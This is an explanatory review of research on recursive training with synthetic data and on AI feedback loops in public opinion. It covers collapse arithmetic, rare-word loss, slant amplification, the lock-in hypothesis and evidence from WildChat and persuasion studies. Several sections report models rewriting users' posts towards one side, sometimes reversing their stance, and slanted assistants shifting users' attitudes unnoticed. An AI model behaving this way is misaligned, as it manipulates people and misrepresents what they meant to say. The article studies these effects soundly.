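A developer can give real data more influence than its share of the archive, for example by repeating it. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, calculated the best weighting for one kind of loop. In each generation, the developer collects fresh real data, adds synthetic data from the latest model and discards everything older, perhaps because a privacy law limits how long a company may keep data. The real data as a whole gets the same weight w in every generation, and the synthetic data gets 1 − w.

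Let k be the number of real items for each synthetic one. The weight that minimizes the long-run error in the mean of a bell curve is

w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, k = 1 and w* = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The long-run error is then 0.618 times what the developer would get from the latest real batch alone. Synthetic data helps here because it carries information from earlier real batches that no longer exist. He and colleagues get the same expression for other models, including logistic regression, when the samples are large.

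Scarce real data is closer to the case that worries people. With one real item for every 100 synthetic ones, k = 0.01 and w* = 0.095. Real data makes up 1% of the items but should get 9.5% of the weight, so each real item should count about ten times as much as a synthetic one. With that weighting, the error is 0.095 times that of the real batch alone. Pooling everything with equal weight gives 0.50, more than five times as much. The best weight therefore changes with the share of real data. As real data becomes scarcer, the weight falls roughly with the square root of k, far more slowly than the share itself.

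The weight w must also exceed a minimum, or the error in the estimated spread grows without limit. For m synthetic items per generation, that minimum is 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)). This is just under 1% for m = 100 and about 0.1% for m = 1,000, or roughly the weight of one synthetic item. The error in the estimated mean stays finite for any constant positive weight.

*Strong Model Collapse* recommends giving synthetic data almost no weight. He and colleagues can recommend substantial weight because their synthetic data has no fixed mismatch with the truth. They also assume that every real batch comes from the true distribution and that the developer can tell real data from synthetic. In an opinion loop, only independent sources should get the tenfold weight, and a filter for AI-generated text cannot identify them.

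### Rare words in *On the Origin of Species*

These results all concern averages and spreads. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no work that connected other kinds of collapse, such as the disappearance of rare content, to how developers handle old data. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) reports a small experiment on this connection.

Le trained word-trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The first model learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks. Each later one learned from a new corpus of the same size, made up of the previous model's output and, in some runs, fresh sentences from the book. The fresh text always comes from the same source, so the world is fixed. Rare words are those outside the thousand most frequent, and coverage is their number in the training corpus relative to the first generation.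 The table gives averages over five runs after 12 generations.

| Training corpus | Rare-word coverage | Coverage from the fresh part alone | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | 0.20 | – | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh | 0.49 | 0.15 | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh | 0.75 | 0.40 | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.3 times |
| Everything accumulated | 1.00 | – | 1.3 times |

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts unseen human text. Coverage was nearly the same with *Moby-Dick*, at 0.18 for all-synthetic text and 0.47, 0.73 and 0.87 for the three mixtures.

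A constant share of fresh text stops the decline, and the size of that share determines how much survives. Ten per cent fresh text alone would supply 15% of the rare words, but the corpus keeps 49% because the models also copy some of the rare words from earlier fresh sentences.

#### Loss by luck alone

Le compared these results with a prediction from population genetics called neutral drift. In a small population, a rare gene variant can vanish because its few carriers happen to leave no descendants, even if the variant does them no harm. Migrants can bring it back. To apply this to text, Le ignored grammar and drew the words of each synthetic corpus at random, in proportion to their counts in the previous one. Fresh sentences served as the migrants.

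If a word occurs once in every 30,000 words, the chance that 30,000 random draws all miss it is about 37%. For a word ten times as common, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. Rare words therefore disappear first, and if all the data is synthetic, they do not return.

This prediction has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the coverage at generation 12 to within 0.007 for every mixture in both books. Random sampling was therefore enough to make the trigram models lose four fifths of the rare words, without any bias against those words.

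Under drift, rare items can disappear quickly even when total collapse takes a very long time. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a similar chain of random draws and ask how long it takes until a single outcome remains. That time is proportional to the amount of data, so with all the world's public text, trillions of models could be trained in succession before anyone noticed the onset of collapse. But an item that occurs once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, however large the corpus.

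#### What a coverage of 1.00 means

When all text accumulates, coverage stays complete because no sentence is ever removed from the training corpus. But coverage doesn't show whether the model uses the rare words or predicts them well. Perplexity on Darwin still rose by a factor of 1.3, as much as with 50% fresh text, which had lost a seventh of the rare words. On *Moby-Dick*, accumulation did slightly worse, with a factor of 1.4 against 1.2 for 50% fresh text. Perplexity averages over all words, so these figures don't isolate the rare ones.

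In another experiment, Le measured rare words in the model itself, using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fresh text from research paper abstracts made up 30% of the training data, and Le compared the result with a model trained only on fresh text. In late generations, the mixed-data model gave frequent words about 81% of the probability that the comparison model gave them, but rare words only about 62% (geometric averages). Le did not repeat this test with accumulated data, so it remains unclear how well a model uses rare words that survive only in the archive.

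A model can also draw on what it learned in pretraining. When Le fine-tuned OPT-125m from its original weights in each generation, using only synthetic Wikipedia-style text, the corpus kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33% expected from drift. The extra words probably came from pretraining, which the loop did not affect. Developers who train each new model from scratch on the latest web data would not have this source.

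### Twenty posts in a growing archive

The same arithmetic applies to opinions, though words are only a stand-in for them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 original posts express an unusual view, and each generation adds another 1,000 posts. At generation 100, the archive still contains all 20, but they make up only 0.02% of it. If a model trains on a random sample of 1,000 posts, the sample will include none of the 20 about four times in five. If it trains on the whole archive, all 20 are included, but they get only 0.02% of the training weight if every post counts equally.

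The view's share of training then depends on the later posts. If about 2% of them still express it, it keeps about 2% of the weight, almost regardless of what happens to the original 20 posts. If people and models stop expressing it, a search of the archive will still find it, but its training weight falls towards zero as the pool grows. To keep it at 2%, the developer would have to count each of the 20 posts about 100 times at generation 100 and about 1,000 times at generation 1,000.

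## Does accumulation protect minority views from a slanted model?

Accumulation, or keeping all the old data, greatly slows the loss of minority views but doesn't stop it. A minority view keeps its share of a growing archive only while later posts express it as often as the original ones did. A slanted model writes posts that express it a little less often, the next model learns from those posts, and the shortfall builds up.

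Gerstgrasser and colleagues' theorem does not show that accumulation protects minority views from a slanted model. It covers random errors, which push a model up as often as down, while a slant pushes it the same way every time.

### Losing a tenth in every generation

Suppose 10% of people hold some view, and every model produces that view a tenth less often than it appears in the training data. If 10% of the training posts express the view, 9% of the model's posts will. Call this slant k, so k = 0.1. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not results from a published study, and they ignore random error.

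The first model trains on original data only. Under replace, the view's share of each later training set is 0.9 times its share of the previous one, so it falls from 10% to 9% to 8.1%.

Under accumulate, the pool at generation n consists of n equal batches. The previous model learned from n − 1 of them and wrote the newest one, in which the view is 1 − k times as common. Averaging over all n batches gives

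new share = old share × (n − 1 + 1 − k) / n = old share × (1 − k/n)

The share therefore falls from 10% to 9.5% to 9.2%, and each drop is smaller than the last. A developer could also reserve a fixed fraction of every training set for original data and fill the rest with the latest model's output. The table shows the share of the training data that expresses the view.

| Scheme | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | In the long run |
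|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 3.9% | 0.0003% | 0 |
| Accumulate | 8.2% | 6.6% | 0, very slowly |
| Constant 10% original data | 6.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Constant 30% original data | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Under accumulation, the minority view's share eventually falls in proportion to n^−0.1, where n is the number of generations. At that rate, the share halves each time the number of generations grows about a thousandfold. Keeping a constant 10% of original data prevents the share from falling below a fixed floor, which accumulation does not do, but accumulation preserves more of the view until about generation 900. A constant 30% overtakes accumulation at generation 12.

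With a slant this mild, the long-run decline to zero matters mostly in theory, since nobody is likely to train 900 generations. A stronger slant severely reduces the view's share much sooner. If each model halves the view's share (k = 0.5), accumulation leaves it at 3.5% at generation 10 and 1.1% at generation 100, while training data that is always 30% original holds it at 4.6%.

In the pollster's regression, random error and slant from generation i both have weight 1/i. The random errors are independent and partly cancel, so their total stays bounded. A slant of size k pushes in the same direction every generation, so its total is roughly k × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which grows without limit as n increases. Larger batches reduce the random error but leave k unchanged.

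### Human text that is only partly independent

A constant share of original data gives the view a floor, and fresh human text could do the same if its authors were independent of the model. Suppose a share f of every training set is fresh human text and the latest model writes the rest. Left to themselves, people would express the view in a share s of their posts, again 10%. But they have also adopted some of the model's outlook. Their posts now express the view at a rate that gives weight 1 − w to s and weight w to the share that the last model learned. The view then settles at

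long-run share = f(1 − w)s / (1 − fw − (1 − f)(1 − k))

The denominator equals f(1 − w) + (1 − f)k, where the first term is the pull of independent opinion and the second is the pull of the slant. The fraction of s that the view keeps is the first term divided by the sum of both.

With f = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the slant's pull is 0.07. If people are fully independent, their pull is 0.3 and the minority view settles at 8.1%. Their pull falls to 0.15 at w = 0.5, where the view settles at 6.8%, and to 0.03 at w = 0.9, where it settles at 3.0%.

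People write 30% of the text in all three cases. A developer who measured the volume of human writing would see no difference between the cases, even with a perfect detector of AI-generated text. To keep the view at 8.1% when w = 0.9, the developer would need 81% human text instead of 30%.

The formula slightly overstates the minority's long-run share, because in it people adopt the mix of views the model learned, before the slant affects it. If they adopt the mix in the model's output instead, the share is 6.4% at w = 0.5 and 2.4% at w = 0.9. If the developer also keeps every earlier batch, the share reaches the same value more slowly.

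### Slant in loops that keep their data

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a loop close to this one, except that its human data is always independent. All old data stays in the pool, and each round adds some examples labelled by people and some labelled by the latest model. The paper proves a limit on how far a slant can grow in such a loop. The limit is the largest gap between a trait's share in the model's output and its share in the training data, multiplied by the ratio of all new examples to new human ones. In the example above, the largest gap is one percentage point and people supply 30% of the new text, so the model's output can lose at most 3.3 points. The training data settles at 8.1%, so the output settles at 7.3%, a loss of 2.7 points. If people supply no new examples, the ratio is infinite and the theorem sets no limit.

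Taori and Hashimoto also show how a model can become slanted without any prejudice in its design. Suppose a dataset contains photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most probable label calls all of them nurses, which maximizes its accuracy but removes doctors from the labels in a single generation. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probability keeps the shares at two thirds and one third. A chatbot that always gives the most common opinion likewise never expresses the others, even if it has learned their shares perfectly.

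The researchers tested the loop on photographs of everyday activities in which 60–80% of the people were labeled "female", with an average of about 70%. The original data stayed in the pool throughout, and people kept adding new labels. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the rate was 97% when the model supplied four fifths of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. In activities where men were the majority, predictions became more male, so the minority's share of predictions fell in both cases.

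Most of that loss came before the loop started. The minority's share fell from 30% to 10% in the first model, and feedback then reduced it to between 3% and 5%. In another test, half of the pictures showed dogs, and the share of "dog" predictions rose by less than one percentage point over the experiment. The same loop can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on how faithfully each model reproduces its training data.

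The way a model generates text also matters. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences and counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetition. Under beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the average count rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When the model sampled its words, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

#### Political news and seeded personalities

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied political opinion directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and used a classifier to label the articles it wrote. The first fine-tuned model's articles were 53.7% right-leaning. When synthetic articles replaced the old ones in each round, this share peaked at 67.6% in generation 6. When all the articles accumulated, it was 42.7% at generation 10, and when 10% of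 the real articles went into every round, it was 41.9%.

Keeping real articles brought the share of right-leaning articles below where it had started, though still above their original third. This is better than the arithmetic with a constant slant would suggest. The experiment has two weaknesses. GPT-2 always wrote the most probable continuation, which is the method most likely to create a slant. By generation 10 of replacement, the text was also largely incoherent, so a label such as "right-leaning" may not mean much.

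Wang and colleagues also ran a loop that started only from centrist articles. Although every round included 10% of the real articles, centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, while text quality did not decline. They conclude that a slant can grow without model collapse in the sense of declining text quality. That is plausible, but this result supports it only weakly, because all the original articles were centrist. The model was moving closer to its original data and may simply have been learning that data better. They did not test accumulation in this loop.

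The best evidence against a steadily growing slant comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, including mystical bliss, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. In each later cycle, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same starting model on only the previous model's output. The trait grew clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents, and mostly persisted or faded in the rest.

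The exceptions were fragile. In one chain of chat models, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth cycle when it had learned from 26. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 cycles without strengthening, which corresponds to a k close to zero.

This is reassuring about runaway growth but less so about minority views. Seeded traits often faded, and minority opinions may be like them in being unusual for the underlying model. Roe and colleagues also found one setting in which traits reliably grew. They kept updating the same model, each time training it to prefer its own recent answers to the original model's. The growth mostly disappeared when they restarted from the original model in every cycle.

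Average performance may not reveal a growing slant. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that when language models were repeatedly trained on synthetic biographies, their demographic biases grew before performance declined on standard measures.

These experiments don't support a single value of k. The slant can be close to zero in one loop and large in another, and it can change when real data stays in the pool. The effect on opinion depends on whether the models people use now have a consistent slant on contested topics.

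### What nine models did to contested posts

The rewriting experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues is the most direct evidence that they do, since the models were told to preserve each post's meaning. The experiment used nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen), all with openly available weights except gpt-5.6-luna. In one task, the models turned single-sentence arguments from the web into posts, and in the other they improved existing Twitter posts. The experiment used three differently worded requests for each text and collected five responses to each request.

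The researchers scored each text by comparing it with human texts already labelled "in favour" or "against". Five language-processing models each estimated which group the text resembled more, and the score was a weighted average of their estimates. On human texts, this method picked the correct side 87–90% of the time.

One of the Gemma models pushed posts towards "in favour" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" only on atheism. Other models showed similar patterns, though a few combinations of model and topic had no clear slant. A simple left–right bias would not favour both Clinton and Trump, so some of the slant may come from a tendency to make every post more upbeat. That would still disadvantage people who write to object to something.

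The researchers also asked each model for its opinion on each topic. The correlation between that opinion and the slant of the edits was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in slant. Models whose stated opinion of atheism was favourable still edited posts against it. A developer who tests a chatbot only by asking for its opinions could therefore miss how it affects other people's views.

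#### Posts that changed sides

The main analysis excludes posts that switched sides when rewritten, since few users would publish a version that contradicts their view. These switches are still informative because they mostly went in one direction. On feminism, the smaller Gemma model turned 61% of "against" posts into "in favour" posts, but only 0.4% of "in favour" posts into "against" posts. For gpt-5.6-luna, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. For example, one user mocked a report of Arctic ice cracking in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The model's version described the thinning ice as alarming and ended with a call for climate action.

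These rates give a rough estimate of k in the extreme case where every user accepts the edit. If 10% of posts on feminism are against it, one round of edits by gpt-5.6-luna lowers that share to about 8.9%, a reduction close to the slant of a tenth in the table above. The Gemma model lowers it to 4.3%.

The share of posts against feminism would not fall to zero, because a few posts switch in the other direction. Switches in the two directions balance when the share is 4.7% under gpt-5.6-luna's rates and 0.7% under Gemma's. In an accumulating pool with gpt-5.6-luna's rates, the share would still be about 7% at generation 100.

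Real users would reject many of these edits, so the effect on what people publish is probably smaller. The scores also have limits. One post in the "against atheism" group is a joke about being scared of becoming a vicar, which does not clearly argue against atheism. No human readers judged the rewrites in this experiment.

#### One line in Grok's instructions

A slant can also come from a company's instructions to its model. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited "Explain this post", a feature on X where the chatbot Grok adds context to posts. Using X's published instructions, they gave Grok 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, and another model classified the 1,170 claims Grok returned. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's stance, compared with more than half for pro-life posts.

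They traced most of this difference to one guideline, which asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The audit covers one topic and uses posts from 2016. The slant in the audit was also opposite to that in the rewriting experiment, where edits tended to favour abortion. Two products may therefore slant the same public debate differently, and the slants could partly offset each other if people used both.

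### Innate opinion as a source that is never discarded

These experiments measure single edits. To estimate what many edits do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, each person has an innate opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and updates their current opinion in steps:

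new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions they see

The number λ measures the person's stubbornness. If it were zero, people would keep averaging one another's views, as in an older model by French and DeGroot, and a connected population would typically reach consensus. Because λ is above zero, some disagreement remains.

In the extension, people see one another's opinions only after an AI system has edited them. The edit moves each opinion part of the way towards a neutral point ν, the one opinion the AI leaves unchanged:

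edited opinion = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The edit is stronger when m is smaller. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who has a fixed opinion and influences everyone.

In this example, the population is fully mixed, meaning everyone pays equal attention to everyone else. The average innate opinion is 0.5, the AI's neutral point is 0.8 and m = 0.9. A single edit moves an average post from 0.5 to 0.53. If stubbornness is 0.3, the average opinion after one step is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.521. The AI then edits new posts that average 0.521, and the next average opinion is 0.534.

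The average settles at 0.557, almost twice as far from 0.5 as a single edit would take it. If stubbornness is only 0.1, it settles at 0.642, nearly five times as far. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove the general rule for populations like this one:

total shift = (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)) × pull of a single edit

With no stubbornness, the average would end up at the AI's neutral point of 0.8. The innate opinions, which enter every step with the same weight λ, prevent this.

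Innate opinion plays the same role here as reserved original data does in training. The two calculations are identical if stubbornness (λ) stands for the share of original data, m stands for 1 − k, and the neutral point is zero. A stubbornness of 0.3 then corresponds to a constant 30% share of original data. An accumulating archive gives less protection in the long run, because the original data's direct share of it falls as 1/n while λ stays the same.

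#### Two groups that mostly listen to themselves

The average doesn't show whether different views survive. Suppose the population has two equal-sized groups. Everyone gives 90% of their attention to their own group and 10% to the other, and stubbornness is 0.3. Without AI, social influence reduces the gap between the groups to 68% of its innate size. With the same AI edits as before, the gap falls to 60%.

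If the groups start at 0.2 and 0.8, they settle at about 0.30 and 0.70 without AI, and at 0.38 and 0.74 with it. The group that opposes the policy moves further because its views are further from the AI's neutral point. The two groups still disagree, so under these assumptions the AI reduces diversity without eliminating it. Conversation between people reduces diversity more than the AI does.

#### Simulations on real networks

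For a more realistic test, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinions on a part of the Twitter network with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections. They fitted the AI's edits to the results of the rewriting experiment and assigned the users' innate opinions at random. When 60% of users had the smaller Gemma model edit their posts on abortion, the average opinion shifted up to 8.9 times as far as it would from a single round of edits.

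The largest shifts occurred when innate opinions were almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. A slanted model can therefore strengthen or weaken a minority, depending on which side it favours. The simulations are a weaker guide to views held by only a few per cent, which are further from an even split.

These simulations use a real network, but they calculate changes of opinion with the Friedkin-Johnsen model. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's claim that this is the only model of its kind tested in a consistent series of experiments on people, which is a good reason to prefer it to its rivals. But Tsirtsis and colleagues did not measure whether anyone who read an edited post changed their opinion. Their AI also never retrains on the posts it has edited, so the simulation covers only half of an AI-mediated opinion loop. Nor does it account for the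 possibility that people mistake an echo of their own views for new evidence.

### When innate opinions form under AI influence

The protection comes entirely from people's innate opinions, which the model assumes are fixed. In one variant, Tsirtsis and colleagues let people become less stubborn as the opinions around them move away from their own innate opinions, but those innate opinions still never change.

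This is reasonable for an adult who settled their view on the death penalty decades ago, but less so for a teenager who first learns about nuclear power from a chatbot, or for anyone forming an opinion on a new topic. Their innate opinion may already include the model's slant, which stubbornness then preserves.

A simple extension, again illustrative arithmetic, shows how much depends on this. It keeps the fully mixed population with stubbornness 0.3, but each new cohort of people starts with the average opinion the previous cohort reached. The first cohort settles at 0.557, as before, the fifth at 0.695 and the tenth at 0.763, close to the AI's neutral point of 0.8. Later cohorts are just as stubborn as the first, but the starting opinions they hold on to are closer to that neutral point.

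The gap between the two groups shrinks in the same way. If each cohort inherits its own group's latest opinion, the gap falls to 8% of its original size after five cohorts. It would fall to 15% without any AI, so most of the narrowing in this example comes from inheriting and averaging opinions. The AI makes the groups converge faster and determines which opinion they converge on.

Independent sources can stop the drift if they keep influencing each new cohort. Suppose half of a cohort's innate opinion comes from families or communities that remain at 0.5, and the other half from the previous cohort. The average then never exceeds about 0.60. If only a tenth comes from those sources, the average reaches 0.71.

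Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to reality. The co-writing experiment by Jakesch and colleagues measured attitudes right after a single session, so it can't distinguish a temporary shift from a change in the view people return to. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study on a real platform, which could show how much edited posts influence their readers. To find out where innate opinions come from, researchers would have to follow young people for years and compare those who began using chatbots early with those who began late.

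## Can the loop lock a population into one view, and is there evidence that it does?

In a mathematical model, the loop can lock a population into one view under conditions that look mild. In experiments, AI has changed what people write and, at least briefly, what they think. Nobody has yet shown that a deployed AI model became narrower because its developer retrained it on data from users it had influenced.

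The mathematical model comes from *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and so entrenched that opposing evidence can hardly change it. In their model, the AI keeps learning from the people it advises, unlike in the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 100 people want to know how many points an AI tutor adds to a pupil's test score. There is a true answer, µ, and the same three things happen in every round:

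1. Each person makes a private observation, which is µ plus random noise, and averages it with all their earlier ones.
2. The AI pools everyone's latest beliefs into one answer, giving more weight to people who are more confident.
3. Each person combines their private average with the AI's latest answer, which they treat as evidence from an independent source.

In the third step, the person mistakenly counts their earlier belief twice, because the AI's answer already includes it, and so becomes too confident. The AI then learns the inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else. Qiu and colleagues see the same mistake in real life, where developers assume the model hasn't influenced human feedback and users treat the chatbot as an objective third party.

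The model measures confidence as precision, the reciprocal of variance. If the noise has variance 1, the precision of a belief is the number of observations it appears to rest on. Two numbers describe trust. The AI counts a fraction λ1 of each person's stated confidence, and each person counts a fraction λ2 of the AI's. A value of 0 means ignoring the other side, and 1 means taking its confidence at face value. With N agents in total (the AI and N − 1 people), the rules are:

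person's confidence = own observations so far + λ2 × AI's confidence one round ago

AI's confidence = own observations so far + (N − 1)λ1 × each person's confidence one round ago

A person's confidence therefore comes back to them two rounds later, multiplied by (N − 1)λ1λ2. If this product is below 1, the echo fades. If it is above 1, the echo is louder each time it returns. The threshold is

(N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1

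With 100 people and one AI, N = 101, and trust of 0.1 in each direction exactly meets the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Any trust above 0.1 in each direction crosses it, even if each side discounts almost nine tenths of what the other claims to know.

The table follows from the two rules, with the AI making one observation per round like everyone else.

| | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
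|---|---|---|
| Observations one person has made | 10 | 20 |
| Observations the whole group has made | 1,010 | 2,020 |
| Observations each person's belief appears to rest on, if trust is 0.05 each way | 13 | 27 |
| The same, if trust is 0.2 each way | 1,019 | about 1,050,000 |

People in this model keep all their private observations, just as the accumulate scheme keeps the original data, and add new independent ones every round. In Turgeman and Tirer's study of repeated estimation, a steady supply of independent data was enough to bring the error down to zero. It is not enough here, because each round adds to the private evidence but multiplies the double-counted confidence. By round 20, with trust at 0.2, the 20 observations that a person has added directly carry about 0.002% of the weight in their belief.

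### How false is a locked-in belief?

In Qiu and colleagues' theorem, beliefs settle on the true value with probability one at or below the threshold and probability zero above it. The printed theorem refers to each person's private average, which cannot be right, because that average contains only independent observations and so settles on the truth whatever the AI does. The result does hold for the aggregate belief, which combines the private average with the AI's answer and is used in the appendix proof.

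In the theorem, "false" means anything other than exactly µ, so a locked-in belief could be only very slightly wrong. With trust at 0.2, the equations give each observation about a quarter of the weight of one made two rounds earlier, so the final belief depends almost entirely on the first few rounds. Those rounds are still good evidence because they include observations from 100 people. The group ends up far too confident in a belief that is nearly right, with a typical error that works out to less than a tenth of the noise in a single observation.

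Lock-in would do harm if the early evidence misled everyone in the same direction, or if the truth changed later. For example, if a better AI tutor came out in round 30, people whose beliefs seem to rest on a million observations would barely react to new observations.

Below the threshold, everyone also ends up agreeing, but on the right answer. The theorem does not predict how many views remain on a question with no right answer, such as whether the death penalty is ever just.

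How easily the threshold is crossed in practice depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues concede that people discount large groups, and that a poll of five million may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. How the AI combines people's confidence matters as much. If it averaged their confidence instead of adding it up, λ1 would be 1/(N − 1) and lock-in would require λ2 > 1, meaning people would have to give the AI's answer more than its face value. Qiu and colleagues don't estimate λ1 or λ2 for a real chatbot.

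#### People who ignore the AI

Qiu and colleagues extend the result to people with different levels of trust. The product in the threshold becomes a sum over people. Each person's term is the AI's trust in them multiplied by their trust in the AI, so someone who ignores the AI adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose 50 of the 100 people ignore the AI, and all other trust is 0.2. The sum is 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2, which is still above the threshold of 1. The 50 independent people each find the truth, while the AI and its 50 users lock in. Giving the independent people ten times as much weight in the AI's learning would improve the early evidence but leave the sum at 2. To get the sum below 1, the developer would have to cut the AI's trust in its users to less than 0.1.

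In this model, independent sources cannot prevent lock-in, even with a large fixed weight, unless the developer also discounts the people the AI has already influenced. That requires knowing who they are.

### A hundred simulated Redditors

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The same model played an "authority" that read the group's opinions and based its advice on them. Two of the four topics were population decline and whether history will judge the late US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure for not retiring earlier. After each consultation, the simulated people restated their beliefs in under ten words, and GPT-4.1 placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

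Opinions on all four topics converged near the ends of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and gathered around 0.9 within 200 rounds. The pattern held in eight runs. Some simulated people changed sides. One who had feared that a shrinking workforce would hurt innovation ended up welcoming population decline, provided governments managed it well.

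The instructions probably explain part of the convergence. They described the authority to the simulated people as having expertise, and they required an unambiguous stance rather than answers such as "it's a complex issue", which makes it hard to stay in the middle of the scale. They also required the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs. When people keep copying a choice from a finite list, some items disappear by chance, as the rare words did in Le's experiment on Darwin. We therefore can't conclude from the convergence that double counting caused it.

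The simulation did not retrain any model between rounds or introduce new evidence about the topics. Qiu and colleagues call it simplified and want a version in which people receive evidence as well as advice, because lock-in means that evidence no longer changes people's opinions. Convergence among 100 copies of one small model is weak evidence that 100 people would converge.

### A year of ChatGPT conversations

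Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a dataset of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. It contains 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over 12 months, all with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated.

They tested whether the ideas in users' own messages became less diverse, and whether the decline sped up when a new version of the model replaced the old one. A new version has usually learned from more recent human data, so a faster decline would be consistent with a feedback loop.

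A language model first listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change". Software then arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with small clusters of related concepts inside larger ones. For any two concepts, there is a smallest cluster that contains both. If T is the size of the tree and C the size of that cluster, the main measure is

lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of T/C over random pairs) / log T

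The score is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree with a million entries, concepts that always share a cluster of 1,000 score 0.5. The main analysis kept only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design to test whether new versions affected diversity. They fitted one curve to diversity before each version change and another after it, then tested whether the slope changed abruptly on that date. Most other influences, such as a growing user base, change gradually and should not cause an abrupt change in slope.

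On the main measure, the slope turned downward at all three version changes with enough data, and each result was statistically significant. Other measures mostly showed the same pattern, though results for the last change to GPT-3.5 were mixed, and one measure of topic variety rose.

The trends over the whole year are harder to interpret, because diversity fell significantly in conversations with GPT-4 but rose significantly in those with GPT-3.5. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political concepts.

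They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for language, date and length of conversation, among other things. Diversity fell after version changes in all six analyses, but the drop was significant in only two, both of which used secondary measures that ignore most of the tree. On the main measure, which covered 181 users here, the p-value was 0.07.

#### What the WildChat results can support

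Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence. They say they could not rule out every other explanation and are not certain why diversity drops when a new version arrives.

A new version of a model differs from the old one in more than its training data. It may be better at some tasks, refuse others or answer in another style, and users may change what they ask for in response. A bend in the curve on the day of the switch would reflect all of these changes.

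OpenAI may never have trained on these conversations, so the argument also depends on WildChat users being similar to ChatGPT users in general. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat users with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, found that the two groups differed, and warned that results from WildChat may not apply to the average user.

Lineage diversity also measures differences of opinion only indirectly. Two people who argue opposite sides of abortion both mention abortion, so their messages can look alike. If users of a new version wrote about fewer subjects but disagreed about them as much as before, lineage diversity would still fall.

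### Do opinions narrow, or only their wording?

Randomised experiments can show AI's effect on people more clearly, though over minutes rather than years. The results depend heavily on whether the AI favours one side.

When an AI writing assistant favours one side of an issue, it pulls people towards that side. In two preregistered experiments, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*) had 2,582 people write about contested issues while an assistant offered slanted completions. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Both the participants' texts and their answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice the slant. *Science Advances* published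 the work in March 2026.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also changed people's views more than ready-made arguments did, possibly because people who accept a suggestion then treat the view as one they have expressed themselves.

If everyone used an assistant with the same slant, opinion would probably narrow, because people who disagreed with it would have the furthest to move. But the researchers chose the slant in the experiments, so the results don't show what ordinary chatbots do.

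#### Ordinary chatbots and the spread of opinion

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested six widely used models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, without telling them to persuade anyone. The study randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk with a chatbot about either policy proposals or, in the control group, travel. The 65 proposals covered taxes, energy, voting and rules for chatbots. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average.

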